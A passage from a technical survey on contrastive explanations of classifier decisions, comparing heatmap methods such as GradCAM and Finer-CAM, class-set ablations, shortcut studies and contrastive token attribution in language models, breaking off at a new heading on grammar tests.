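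Someone reading a heatmap often can't tell which output it explains. Wang and Wang point out that models built with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually output logits rather than probabilities. Explanation software may therefore apply a method designed for probabilities to logits without anyone noticing. An explanation should specify which of these it used.

### Tests on photographs of birds

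Wang and Wang tested the difference on a network that identifies 200 bird species. They used GradCAM, a popular method that finds which patterns in a late layer of the network raise a chosen output and shows where they occur in the image. For each photograph, they made one set of heatmaps from the logits and another using weighted contrast. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive scores and ran the network again. They repeated the test keeping only the regions with negative scores.

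The outcome was the *relative probability* of the two leading species, meaning each one's share of their combined probability. Photographs counted only if the second species had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, blurring the same number of pixels for both kinds of heatmap.

| Species and regions kept | Original study, logit | Original study, weighted | Reproduction, logit | Reproduction, weighted |
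|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top species, whole image | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Top species, positive regions | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top species, negative regions | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second species, whole image | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Second species, positive regions | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second species, negative regions | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

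In the reproduction, keeping the top species' positive regions raised its relative probability from 0.712 to 0.747 with the logit heatmaps and to 0.858 with the weighted ones. The difference was larger for the second species. Keeping its positive regions put it well ahead of the top species on average with the weighted heatmaps, but not with the logit heatmaps. Keeping the regions that the logit heatmaps marked as *negative* for the second species raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.402, when it should have lowered it.

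Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numbers well, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals. They suspect that they drew the heatmaps differently from the original paper, which didn't describe its method in detail. They also contradict Wang and Wang's statement that ordinary heatmaps have much larger positive areas than negative ones.

A second experiment was hard to repeat from its published description. Wang and Wang had used nine networks and 50,000 images, changing every pixel of an image very slightly in the direction given by each type of score. Eriksson and colleagues found errors in the published equations and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on the changes was three times the reported one. With these corrections, changes based on the max or weighted scores raised the chosen class's probability and the network's accuracy, while changes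 based on the single-logit or mean scores mostly raised the logit.

Eriksson and colleagues also tried GradCAM on a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and mixes information from distant patches in every layer. Most of the heatmaps had no visible relation to the image, with or without a contrast. A method that traces the network's attention back to the patches worked better.

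The advantage of weighted contrast almost disappeared when one species dominated. In photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the top species had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions changed that average to 0.981 with the logit heatmaps and 0.979 with the weighted ones. Keeping its negative regions still produced some difference, with averages of 0.442 for the logit heatmaps and 0.351 for the weighted ones. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the second species in these photographs was often barely more likely than the third, so the contributions of many weak rivals largely cancelled each other out.

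### What averaging over all the rivals leaves out

With many classes, mean contrast has the same cancellation problem on every image. Wang and Wang found that their mean-contrast heatmaps for birds looked almost the same as ordinary GradCAM heatmaps. Each of the 199 rivals counted equally, so the one or two species that the network might have chosen instead had little effect on the result.

Piland and colleagues measured this on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average squared difference between the mean-contrast and ordinary GradCAM heatmaps was below 0.001 for all four networks they tested, compared with between 0.03 and 0.09 for max contrast. They see the close match as an advantage, because people can replace ordinary GradCAM without losing the explanations they are used to. But if the two heatmaps are the same,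 mean contrast can't help someone who wants to know what separated two similar classes. The match also suggests that these networks had no large shift common to all classes, since mean contrast would have removed it and changed the heatmap.

Piland and colleagues also give a statistical argument for the mean. If the rivals' logits vary independently, the variance of their average shrinks as the number of classes grows, while a score based on the strongest rival stays noisy. They therefore recommend the mean when there are many classes with widely spread logits. Averaging makes the heatmap more stable, but it can still leave out the rival the reader asked about.

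*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* introduced an early method of this kind, contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, which worked well for classes that look very different. It compares "zebra", for example, with an artificial class, "non-zebra". The method passes the zebra score back to the pixels twice, first through the zebra output and then spread evenly over all the other outputs. Each pass produces a heatmap. The method subtracts the second heatmap from the first and sets negative values to zero. On photographs with a zebra and an elephant, each animal's new heatmap highlighted only that animal. But the heatmaps for similar classes remained similar, as one would expect when every rival counts equally.

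Max contrast compares each class only with its strongest rival. Wang and Wang note that the heatmaps for the top two classes are exact opposites, because each is the other's strongest rival. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the top-ranked species, groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked, shiny cowbird. The weighted heatmaps showed that the head supported the cowbird more, which the max heatmaps couldn't show.

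### Comparing a class with its closest relatives

Finer-CAM subtracts an adjustable fraction of one similar class's logit. It applies GradCAM or a related method to

logit of c − γ · logit of d

where d is the similar class. With γ = 0 this is an ordinary heatmap, and with γ = 1 it is a full comparison. By default, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and average the results for the three most similar classes. A lower value keeps more of the animal's outline, which helps viewers see where they are looking.

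The lower value also brings back part of the shift problem, because only γ = 1 removes a shared shift completely. For the original zebra model and the foil horse, γ = 0.6 gives scores of 2, 0.8 and 0.8. Adding 10 points for hooves to every class changes the scores to 2, 4.8 and 0.8 but doesn't change any decision.

To test the heatmaps, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest scores and measured how much more the chosen class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On the bird dataset CUB-200, this relative drop was 0.101 with GradCAM and 0.112 with Finer-CAM. Finer-CAM also raised it from 0.174 to 0.192 on a dataset of 525 bird species and from 0.055 to 0.060 on cars. The gains are consistent but modest, at about a tenth. A standard deletion test, which tracks only the chosen class's probability as more pixels are removed, gave 0.024 for both methods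 on CUB-200.

The result depended on the comparison class. On the larger bird dataset, using only the second most likely species gave a relative drop of 0.198, but using only the fourth gave 0.174, the same as using no comparison class. For one bird, ordinary GradCAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, but comparisons with three other yellow-bodied species highlighted the wing, the head and the back.

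Finer-CAM also works *zero-shot*, without a classifier trained for the task. CLIP can score how well an image matches a text, so the user can type in both the fact and the foil. Zhang and colleagues asked for "red epaulets", the coloured shoulder patches on some birds, and got only a weak response. When they subtracted the score for "bird", the method located the patches much more accurately. They also used this to check whether the regions a trained classifier used to separate two species matched the traits experts list for them. The user's texts are the only alternatives in such a comparison, so an explanation should quote them.

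### Grouping classes that compete for the same object

A classifier's most likely labels for a photograph may refer to different objects in it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, use a picture of musical instruments as an example. A network's probabilities for the picture were 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. Cello and violin referred to the instrument on the right, and the other three labels to the one on the left.

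Weighted contrast is misleading here because acoustic guitar has about 55% of the remaining probability and violin only 14%. The heatmap for cello would therefore mostly show how the cello differs from the guitar, a separate object in the picture. It wouldn't explain much about why the network classified the right-hand object as a cello rather than a violin.

Xie and colleagues group the classes that a network tends to confuse, by finding labels that often appear together among its top answers for the training images. They then produce two sets of heatmaps. The first compares each group with the other groups, treating a group as one class whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. The second compares the classes within each group. In the example, the first set located the two instruments. The second showed that the bottom of the body favoured cello over violin, while the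 middle of the strings favoured violin.

The groups come from the network's behaviour, so they can differ from what a person would expect. Screwdriver and syringe ended up close together because they look alike to the network, while computer mouse and keyboard did so only because they often appear in the same photograph. The way the two objects look may therefore not explain why the network answered "keyboard" rather than "mouse".

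Xie and colleagues asked 120 students to match pairs of heatmaps with the right labels. With separate heatmaps for each class, students on a machine learning course were right 45% of the time and first-year students 40%, no better than guessing. With the two-stage method, they were right 83% and 75% of the time. With an earlier contrastive method that doesn't group the classes, they were right 57% and 51% of the time. That method also multiplies its heatmaps instead of subtracting them, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the grouping.

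### Keeping only the difference between two classes

Jacovi and colleagues apply the contrast inside the network, to the list of numbers h that reaches the last layer. They subtract the foil's row of weights from the fact's row to get a direction, u. Multiplying u by h and adding up the products gives the fact's lead over the foil. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so they discard it:

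projection of h = ((u · h) / (u · u)) · u

In the zebra model, h is the list of features, which is (1, 1, 1) for the example image. This calculation leaves out the classes' starting scores because they don't depend on the features. Against horse, u is (2, 0, 0) and the projection is (1, 0, 0), which keeps only the stripes. Against tiger, u is (0, 2, 2) and the projection is (0, 1, 1), which keeps the hooves and the mane.

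The projection preserves the size of the lead but not always its source. For an image with stripes and hooves but no mane, the projection against tiger is (0, 0.5, 0.5), as if the animal had half a mane. Jacovi and colleagues therefore also remove a word or concept from the input or from h, and measure the change in

probability of the fact / (probability of the fact + probability of the foil)

They illustrate the purpose with the biography of a Dr Ismaili, who is affiliated with a medical centre and specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery. "Dr" and "medical centre" help explain why a model would label him a dentist rather than an accountant, but not why it would choose dentist over surgeon, because dentists and surgeons both work in medicine. Explaining that choice requires a word such as "oral".

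They found a similar pattern in a language model that reads two sentences and decides how they are related. The first sentence can *entail* the second, contradict it, or do neither (*neutral*). Models often answer "entailment" when all the important words in the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap from h reduced entailment's share against neutral by 0.433 on average, but its share against contradiction by only 0.006. Overlap was therefore a reason to choose entailment over neutral, but hardly a reason to choose it over contradiction. Consistent with this, when the words overlapped, the model answered "entailment" 64% of the time, "contradiction" 29% and "neutral" only 6%.

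Despite the 0.006, overlap may still have helped rule out contradiction. The removal deletes only information that a weighted sum of the numbers in h can detect, and earlier layers may already have used the overlap. The size of an effect also depends on what the experimenter removes. In the biography classifier, removing everything in h that predicted gender lowered paralegal's share against attorney by about 80 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points from masking names and pronouns. Masking leaves in place other wording that correlates with gender, while the broader removal may also delete information about the job itself, because gender and job are closely linked in the data.

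When Jacovi and colleagues ranked words without naming a foil, the top word was usually the same as when they named one particular foil, often the correct label. An explanation that names no foil may therefore still contrast the model's prediction with one particular class, without identifying that class.

### Which score to use

If the questioner has named a foil, the explainer should use the full difference between the two logits, even when the foil is unlikely or the model is nearly certain. In those cases, weighted contrast would give little information about that foil.

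Weighted contrast works better when nobody has named a foil and several classes came close. The explainer should list the rivals' shares next to the scores, so that in the zebra example the reader can see that hooves scored only 0.13 because tiger's share was small. If one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, weighted and max contrast give almost the same scores, and it is simpler to name that rival. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over hundreds of classes, the explainer should choose a foil, because the pooled comparison may look just like a single-logit heatmap. For images with several objects, the explainer should group the labels first.

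A single logit is still useful for finding the object that a label refers to. Wang and Wang found that logit heatmaps locate objects better, while probability heatmaps bring out the contrast between classes. When there are many classes, mean contrast is harder to recommend for explaining a decision because it changes so little.

The choice between logits and probabilities also depends on the attribution method, but the advice conflicts. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for GradCAM, because of the fading problem, and probabilities for methods such as integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that GradCAM and its relatives did better on probabilities, while integration-based methods did better on logits. Someone explaining a model can try both outputs on a sample of cases, but needs a test that suits the question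 to choose between them.

### Tests that favour one kind of score

Eriksson and colleagues object that Wang and Wang use the class probability to judge explanations in all their results. A score calculated from that probability can be expected to do well on such a test. This is clearest in the experiment with tiny changes to every pixel, where weighted contrast was almost certain to win because the gradient of the probability is, by definition, the best guide to which small changes will raise it. The blurring test is less circular because it makes large changes that a gradient may not predict, but it still favors methods that use the same output as the test.

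The relative drop in the Finer-CAM experiments has a similar bias. It compares the chosen class with the most similar one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second most likely class as the foil directly optimises this measure. Tests based on a single logit have the opposite bias. The test in the paper that introduced contrastive relevance propagation measured how far the correct class's own score fell when a small patch of each image was replaced. On one network, guided backpropagation did best, although the same paper describes its heatmaps as not specific to any class.

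Someone who asks why the model chose one class over another does need a test that involves both. A high score on that test shows that the method found pixels that affect the comparison, but it is weak evidence that the method is better than one built for a different output. Tests that don't reuse the output the method explains give stronger evidence. One is the test in which students matched heatmaps with labels. In another, Jacovi and colleagues added artificial words to the training texts to mark particular classes, so they knew in advance which words should matter and against which foil. Their method ranked those words and foils highest. A third test is to change the class set and check whether the scores change as they should.

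## Testing an explanation by changing the class set

If an explanation depends on the rival classes, it should change predictably when those classes change. A *class-set ablation* tests this by removing, adding or replacing classes and then explaining the same decision again. An experimenter can delete classes at a network's output, give a different list of labels to an image model that accepts any list, or retrain a network on other classes. The first two methods change only which classes compete, while retraining also changes which features the network learns to use.

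### Deleting a class at the output

To delete a class, the experimenter leaves its logit out of the softmax formula. The other logits stay the same, and the network doesn't even have to run again. If the deleted class d had probability p(d), every remaining class c gets

new probability of c = old probability of c / (1 − p(d))

The formula divides all the remaining probabilities by the same number, so the odds between any two of them don't change.

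In the zebra example, deleting okapi raises zebra's probability from 0.56 to 0.71 and horse's from 0.21 to 0.26, but the odds of zebra over horse stay at 2.7 to 1. An explanation of "why zebra rather than horse?" therefore can't change, and its scores remain 2 for stripes and 0 for hooves and mane. An explanation of zebra's probability can change, because it weights each rival by its share of the remaining probability. The table shows these weighted scores after each possible deletion.

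| Class deleted | Zebra's probability | Stripes | Hooves | Mane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| Okapi | 0.71 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Horse | 0.71 | 0 | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| Tiger | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The mane has the highest score with all four classes, but deleting okapi lowers the mane's score to 0.24, because horse then has 88% of the probability not assigned to zebra, and horses also have manes. Deleting horse instead raises the mane's score, because the two remaining alternatives to zebra both have stripes. Both deletions leave the photograph and the network unchanged.

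Removing a class and rerunning the explanation is an easy way to find out which competing class a feature counted against. It can also help identify what an unlabelled heatmap shows. If the heatmap stays exactly the same when the strongest competing class is removed, it probably shows a single logit or a comparison with some other class. If a program's explanation of zebra against horse changes when okapi is removed, the explanation covers something other than that comparison. Some methods use random sampling, so the experimenter should first rerun the explanation with all classes in place to see how much it varies.

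With a thousand classes, most deletions have little effect. A sensible control is to delete a few close rivals, then restore them and delete the same number of very unlikely classes. If both deletions change the explanation equally, the change has little to do with competition from the close rivals.

Deleting the okapi class from a trained network can't show how a network trained without okapis would recognise a zebra. The existing network may have learned to detect manes only because okapis were in its training data, and it still computes the same features after the deletion.

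### Giving an image model a different list of labels

Adding a class to an ordinary classifier usually requires training, but in zero-shot classification with CLIP, the user can simply add a label to the list. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) gives the standard formula:

logit of a label = (similarity between the image and the label's text) / temperature

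CLIP's temperature is a constant learned during training, so each logit depends only on the image and one label's text. Softmax turns the logits of all the labels on the list into probabilities. Adding "donkey" to the list therefore lowers the probability of "zebra" without changing its odds against "horse". A user who wants to know why the answer wasn't "donkey" can then compare the two labels, which isn't possible with a classifier that has no donkey class.

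Some explanations of a CLIP prediction don't depend on the competing labels. The method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) scores the image and the predicted label on many concepts, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and reports the ten concepts with the highest products. For a photograph labelled "sea", the concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible. Like a heatmap for a single logit, this list of concepts doesn't explain why "sea" scored higher than "lake".

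An experimenter who changes the class set has to keep the wording of the remaining labels fixed. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), a language model uses the label hierarchy to write several descriptions of each class, and the system averages their representations. Generating new descriptions from a changed hierarchy can therefore change the logits of the old classes and the odds between them. The same can happen when a language model is given its options in a prompt, because each option can affect the scores of the others.

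Adding a near-duplicate class can also make explanations misleading. If a user adds "plains zebra" to the invented zebra model, with the same weights as "zebra" and almost the same logit, zebra's probability falls from 0.56 to about 0.36. The weighted scores for stripes, hooves and mane fall from 0.94, 0.13 and 1.06 to about 0.41, 0.06 and 0.47, because more than half of the competing classes' probability now belongs to a class that no feature separates from zebra. The features seem to matter less, although the model distinguishes zebras from other animals as well as before. An experimenter should merge such labels before comparing explanations.

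### Retraining on the same images with different labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a set of images that each had both an object label and a scene label. They cut out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into scenes from ten other classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations had 1,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on images with either the object or the scene removed.

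| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Removing the object reduced the object classifier's accuracy to chance, which is 10%, and slightly improved the scene classifier's. Both networks had the same training images and the same number of classes, so the difference came from what the classes were. A heatmap that highlights the object equally strongly for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them. Yang and Kim used this difference to test attribution methods. A method should give the object's pixels a higher average score in the object classifier than in the scene classifier.

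In a second experiment, Yang and Kim kept the ten scene classes and varied how many of them shared a feature. They trained ten scene classifiers. For the first, they pasted a dog into every bamboo forest image and no others. For each later classifier, they added dogs to every image of one more scene class, until all ten classes had dogs. They then measured how well each network recognised bamboo forests with and without the dog.

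Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had dogs, but by at most 2 points when seven or more did. Dogs helped while they ruled out enough of the other scenes, much as stripes help to rule out a horse but not a tiger. The effect dropped suddenly instead of fading with each added class, but each result comes from a single scene class, so the exact position of the drop may not mean much.

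### Coarser and finer classes

Yang and Kim used two unrelated sets of labels, but engineers more often split a class into finer ones or merge several into a broad one.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, used photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. One task was to separate animals from vehicles, and another was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. Both tasks have two classes, but paws or wheels could be enough for the first, while the second requires telling cats from dogs and cars from trucks. They compared networks trained on the two broad classes with networks trained on the finer ones, adding up the finer classes' probabilities within each broad class. Finer labels never helped with animals and vehicles, but consistently helped with the mixed groups. So the number of classes alone doesn't determine which features a network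 needs.

A larger study changed the number of classes and kept the rest of the training the same. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on the ImageNet photographs with between 2 and 64 broad classes and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000. They made the broad classes by splitting the images in half along the main dimensions of another network's internal representation, so two splits gave four classes and three gave eight.

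Keeping only the main dimensions of the 1,000-class network's representation didn't reproduce the eight-class network's, so training on fewer classes did more than simplify the representation. For 82% of 1,854 objects, the eight-class network also matched people's judgments of which objects are similar better than the 1,000-class network did. The choice of classes mattered too, since networks trained on images split by raw pixel patterns, such as brightness and contrast, matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did. Mehta and Bonner measured which images a network represents as similar, which is only indirect evidence about the features that decide a label.

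*Contrastive learning* provides more direct evidence that alternatives shape features. It trains a model to match each item with its own caption and not with the captions of other items. These other captions, called negatives, act like rival classes. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) explains that negatives very similar to the correct match force a model to learn finer distinctions, though they can also lead to overfitting.

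In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied an audio model whose accuracy at recognising emotion in speech had fallen from 34.8% to 21.1% after training on many recordings of spoken words. Further training on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotions raised its accuracy to 50.8%. The same amount of training per clip on 29,428 other clips, whose captions all mentioned emotions or vocal sounds, left its accuracy at 21.0%. If one of those captions described a man yelling with ducks nearby, for example, the model could tell that clip from the others by the ducks alone.

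The two collections also contained different recordings, so Tonmoy ran another test on the larger one. This test kept the audio but collapsed the captions so that they differed only in emotion. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points over three runs. Making the captions in each batch more similar didn't help. The model learned to recognise emotion when it needed emotion to tell the alternatives apart. By the same logic, a classifier should be more likely to learn about manes if its training data includes okapis.

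### Shortcuts and the number of classes

A *shortcut* is an easy feature that gives the right answer in the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as a forest background for deer. A model seems more likely to learn shortcuts when there are few classes, because it has fewer alternatives to rule out. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a version of this idea when it defines a feature as relevant to a task only if the feature has exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. Under this definition, colour can replace shape in a task with two classes of digit if each class has its own colour, but two colours can't separate ten digits. The definition is a simplification, since a real shortcut may identify one class without helping to distinguish the other nine.

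In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for shortcuts in the frequencies of an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry large areas of light and dark to fine ones that carry texture. For each class, their program searched for a set of about 5% of the frequencies that a network could use to recognise the class without the rest. They counted a shortcut as strong if the network still recognised at least 60% of the class's images from these alone.

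In a network with ten ImageNet classes, six had strong shortcuts. One was zebra, which the network recognised 70% of the time from its selected frequencies. In a network of the same type with all 1,000 classes, only 16 classes (1.6%) had strong shortcuts.

This fits the idea that small class sets encourage shortcuts, but the two networks also had different training data, and the search on 1,000 classes was less effective at finding strong shortcuts. The type of network matters too, since the number of strong shortcuts ranged from 16 to 88 among four networks with the same 1,000 classes. The measure also favours small class sets. When the networks classify a filtered zebra image, the zebra class has to outscore nine other classes in one network and 999 in the other, even if both rely on exactly the same texture.

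An experimenter could distinguish some of these possibilities by deleting all but the ten classes from the 1,000-class network's outputs and testing it again on the same filtered images. If it recognised most of them, weaker competition would explain much of the difference. If it still failed, the ten-class network had probably learned to use those frequencies differently.

### When five per cent of the pixels is enough

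Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that networks can classify images from very few pixels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, a program masked pixels one at a time, choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the probability of the predicted class. It stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, or about 51 in a 32-by-32 image. The table shows the results for ResNet18, one type of network.

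| Test images | Trained on whole images | Trained on the same kind of image as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the program | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the chosen pixels were right only 19% of the time. The network assigns a class with high confidence from pixels that mean nothing to a person, which Carter and colleagues call *overinterpretation*.

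One possible reason is that the class set is small and closed. Telling a ship from nine other classes takes much less information than telling it from everything else, and a few blue pixels already make a frog unlikely. The results with random pixels support this. The positions of those pixels carry no information about the class, yet networks trained on them were right about half the time, five times the rate of guessing.

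The other possibility is that the chosen pixels form patterns specific to one network. Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's chosen pixels to a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs with a different random start. The first network classified them with 94.8% accuracy and the second with 25.8%. Two other types of network scored 29.2% and 27.5%. All these networks had the same ten classes, so a small class set can't by itself explain why those particular pixels were enough for the first network, though it may explain why so many different sets of pixels can be enough.

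The program chose the pixels to preserve the network's answer, so the 94.8% is also less surprising than it looks. Carter and colleagues' stronger evidence is that new networks trained on only the chosen pixels did almost as well as networks trained on whole images, even when a different type of network had selected the pixels. They conclude that the pixels contain real patterns that hold across the dataset.

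But the new networks may have learned partly from *which* pixels were left. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the outlines of masks, with no pixel values. The masks came from popular attribution methods applied to CIFAR-10. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. An attribution method tends to mark differently shaped areas for a ship and a frog, so the mask reveals the class. Carter and colleagues chose pixels differently, but their method also started from the predicted class, so their masks could have revealed it too.

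Small sufficient sets also occur with many more classes. Carter and colleagues found that a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes needed on average only 9% of an image to be at least 90% confident. This doesn't rule out an effect from the number of classes, because the images were much larger and the program and confidence threshold were different.

Differences between networks can easily hide an effect of the class set. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserved each network's answer, using 15 networks with the same 1,000 classes. The average size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image across networks, and different types of network tended to need different pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also reports that two types of network often relied on different regions, although the selected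 regions preserved their outputs about equally well.

### Measuring the effect of adding classes

If adding classes leaves the old logits unchanged, the shortest sufficient reason can't get shorter. No published study appears to have measured how much longer it gets in a real network, or how many classes it takes before backgrounds and scattered pixels are no longer sufficient.

The most obvious measurement is the size of the smallest sufficient set. Kelly and colleagues count a set as sufficient if the network still gives the same answer, which is a fair test for class sets of any size. Carter and colleagues require the answer to reach a fixed probability, which is harder to reach with every added class. Suppose a class's logit is 5 higher than each rival's. Its probability is 0.94 with nine rivals but only 0.13 with 999. With a 90% threshold, sufficient sets would therefore seem to grow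 with the number of classes even if the network treated every pair of classes exactly as before.

The two definitions may also explain why these studies disagree about misclassified images. Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger sets for them, while Carter and colleagues found smaller ones. The studies also used different images and networks, so the definition may not be the only cause.

A reason can change without getting longer, so comparing sizes isn't enough. Kelly and colleagues measure overlap with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing. In the zebra example, {stripes, mane} and {stripes, hooves} have a Dice coefficient of 0.5. The same formula can compare the top-scoring features of two attributions, such as the highest 5% of pixels.

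A low overlap doesn't prove that the old reason has failed. After okapi is removed, {stripes, mane} still suffices, but a program may find {stripes, hooves} first. It is better to test the old set directly against the new classes. If the experimenter has added a class, the test shows whether the old features are still enough. If the experimenter has deleted one, the old features are still enough, but the test can show whether any of them has become unnecessary.

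Several controls help to separate the effect of the classes from other causes:

- **Repeat networks.** The experimenter should train several networks on each class set with different random starts. The class set matters only if explanations differ more between class sets than between these repeats. The repeats should be of the same type, since *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that heatmaps agreed much less across types of network than within one.
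- **Random pixels.** A random set of the same size shows how much any few pixels reveal about the class.
- **Masks without pixels.** A network trained only on the masks shows how much their shape gives away. Rong and colleagues reduce this leak by filling each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect.

Retraining with more classes also changes the amount of data, since the network trains on either fewer images per class or more images overall. Pirovano and colleagues found that finer labels tended to help when a network had many adjustable parameters relative to its training images, and to hurt when it had few. A change in explanations could therefore reflect a better or worse network, so the experimenter should compare networks of similar accuracy and repeat the study with different network and dataset sizes.

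Their method of adding up probabilities also suggests comparing explanations of how the same photograph is classified by a network trained on fine classes, by that network after its outputs are merged into broad classes, and by a network trained on the broad classes from the start. Merging the outputs changes only the competition between answers. Any further difference between the merged network and the broadly trained one comes from training. For example, if a mane matters for "zebra" but not for "striped animal" in the same network, the competition explains the change. If the broadly trained network does not use manes at all, its training probably never required them.

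For texts and molecules, an experimenter can do part of this test before training a network. Weinbauer and colleagues count conflicts, where one example contains another with a different label. These conflicts depend only on the data, the labels and the parts that an explanation may select. Merging classes can remove conflicts but never create them, while splitting a class can create them. By counting conflicts under both sets of labels, the experimenter can see whether the change has made sufficient explanations impossible for some examples, for any network.

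## Explaining one word against another in a language model

A language model is also a classifier. It reads a text and gives a logit to every *token* in its vocabulary, a fixed list of words, word pieces and punctuation marks. A program then picks a token using the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step is a separate decision, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the Qwen3 models of 2025 have about 150,000.

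A language model has so many competing words that deleting them one at a time would be slow and mostly pointless. The explainer has to choose a few foils instead, and the choice matters more than it does when the classes are four animals.

### Why "why this word?" gets a poor answer

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced the method of explaining one token against another. In its main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The next word had to be a verb ending in "-ing", suit a dog, and describe something a person might want to stop. An attribution of the logit for "barking" adds up the evidence for all three requirements.

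The word just before the prediction, here "from", often gets the highest score. It matters a great deal because it rules out "bark" and "table". But "crying" and "walking" fit equally well after "from", so it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to either of them. Yin and Neubig found that "dog" stood out when the foil, the word compared with "barking", was "crying", and that "stop" stood out when it was "walking".

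The table illustrates how this happens with invented logits for three possible next words, for the full prompt and for the prompt with one word erased.

| Prompt | barking | crying | walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Without "from" | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Without "dog" | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Without "stop" | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Erasing "from" lowers the logit of "barking" by 5, more than erasing "dog" (3) or "stop" (2). But it lowers the logits of "crying" and "walking" by 5 too, so it doesn't change the lead of "barking" over either word. The 3-point lead over "crying" depends entirely on "dog". The lead over "walking" falls by 3 when "stop" is erased and by 1 when "dog" is erased.

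### Three contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig adapted three common attribution methods by replacing the fact's logit with the fact's logit minus the foil's.

A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The three scores for an input token are:

- **Gradient norm:** the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient with respect to the token's embedding.
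- **Gradient × input:** the same gradient multiplied by the embedding, number by number, and added up.
- **Erasure:** the lead for the full text minus the lead when zeros replace the token's embedding.

For the last two methods, the contrastive score is the fact's ordinary score minus the foil's. This isn't true of the gradient norm, so an explainer has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the gradients are (3, 1) for the fact and (3, −1) for the foil. Both have an L1 norm of 4, so subtracting the norms gives 0. Subtracting the gradients first gives (0, 2), the gradient of the fact's lead over the foil, which has a norm of 2. The gradient norm also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word favoured the fact or the foil.

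Erasure is slower because the model has to run again for each token, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights. The lead equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities, so if a provider reports both, an outsider can delete words from the prompt and measure how the lead changes.

The same subtraction works for translation, which also produces one token at a time. Yin and Neubig examined a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French. The ordinary explanation of "votre", the polite word for "your", highlighted only English words, none of which indicates how formal to be. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite French words the model had already written. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends the method to speech, for example to explain why a system translated "curious" as the feminine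 Italian "curiosa" instead of the masculine "curioso".

### Testing the scores on grammar

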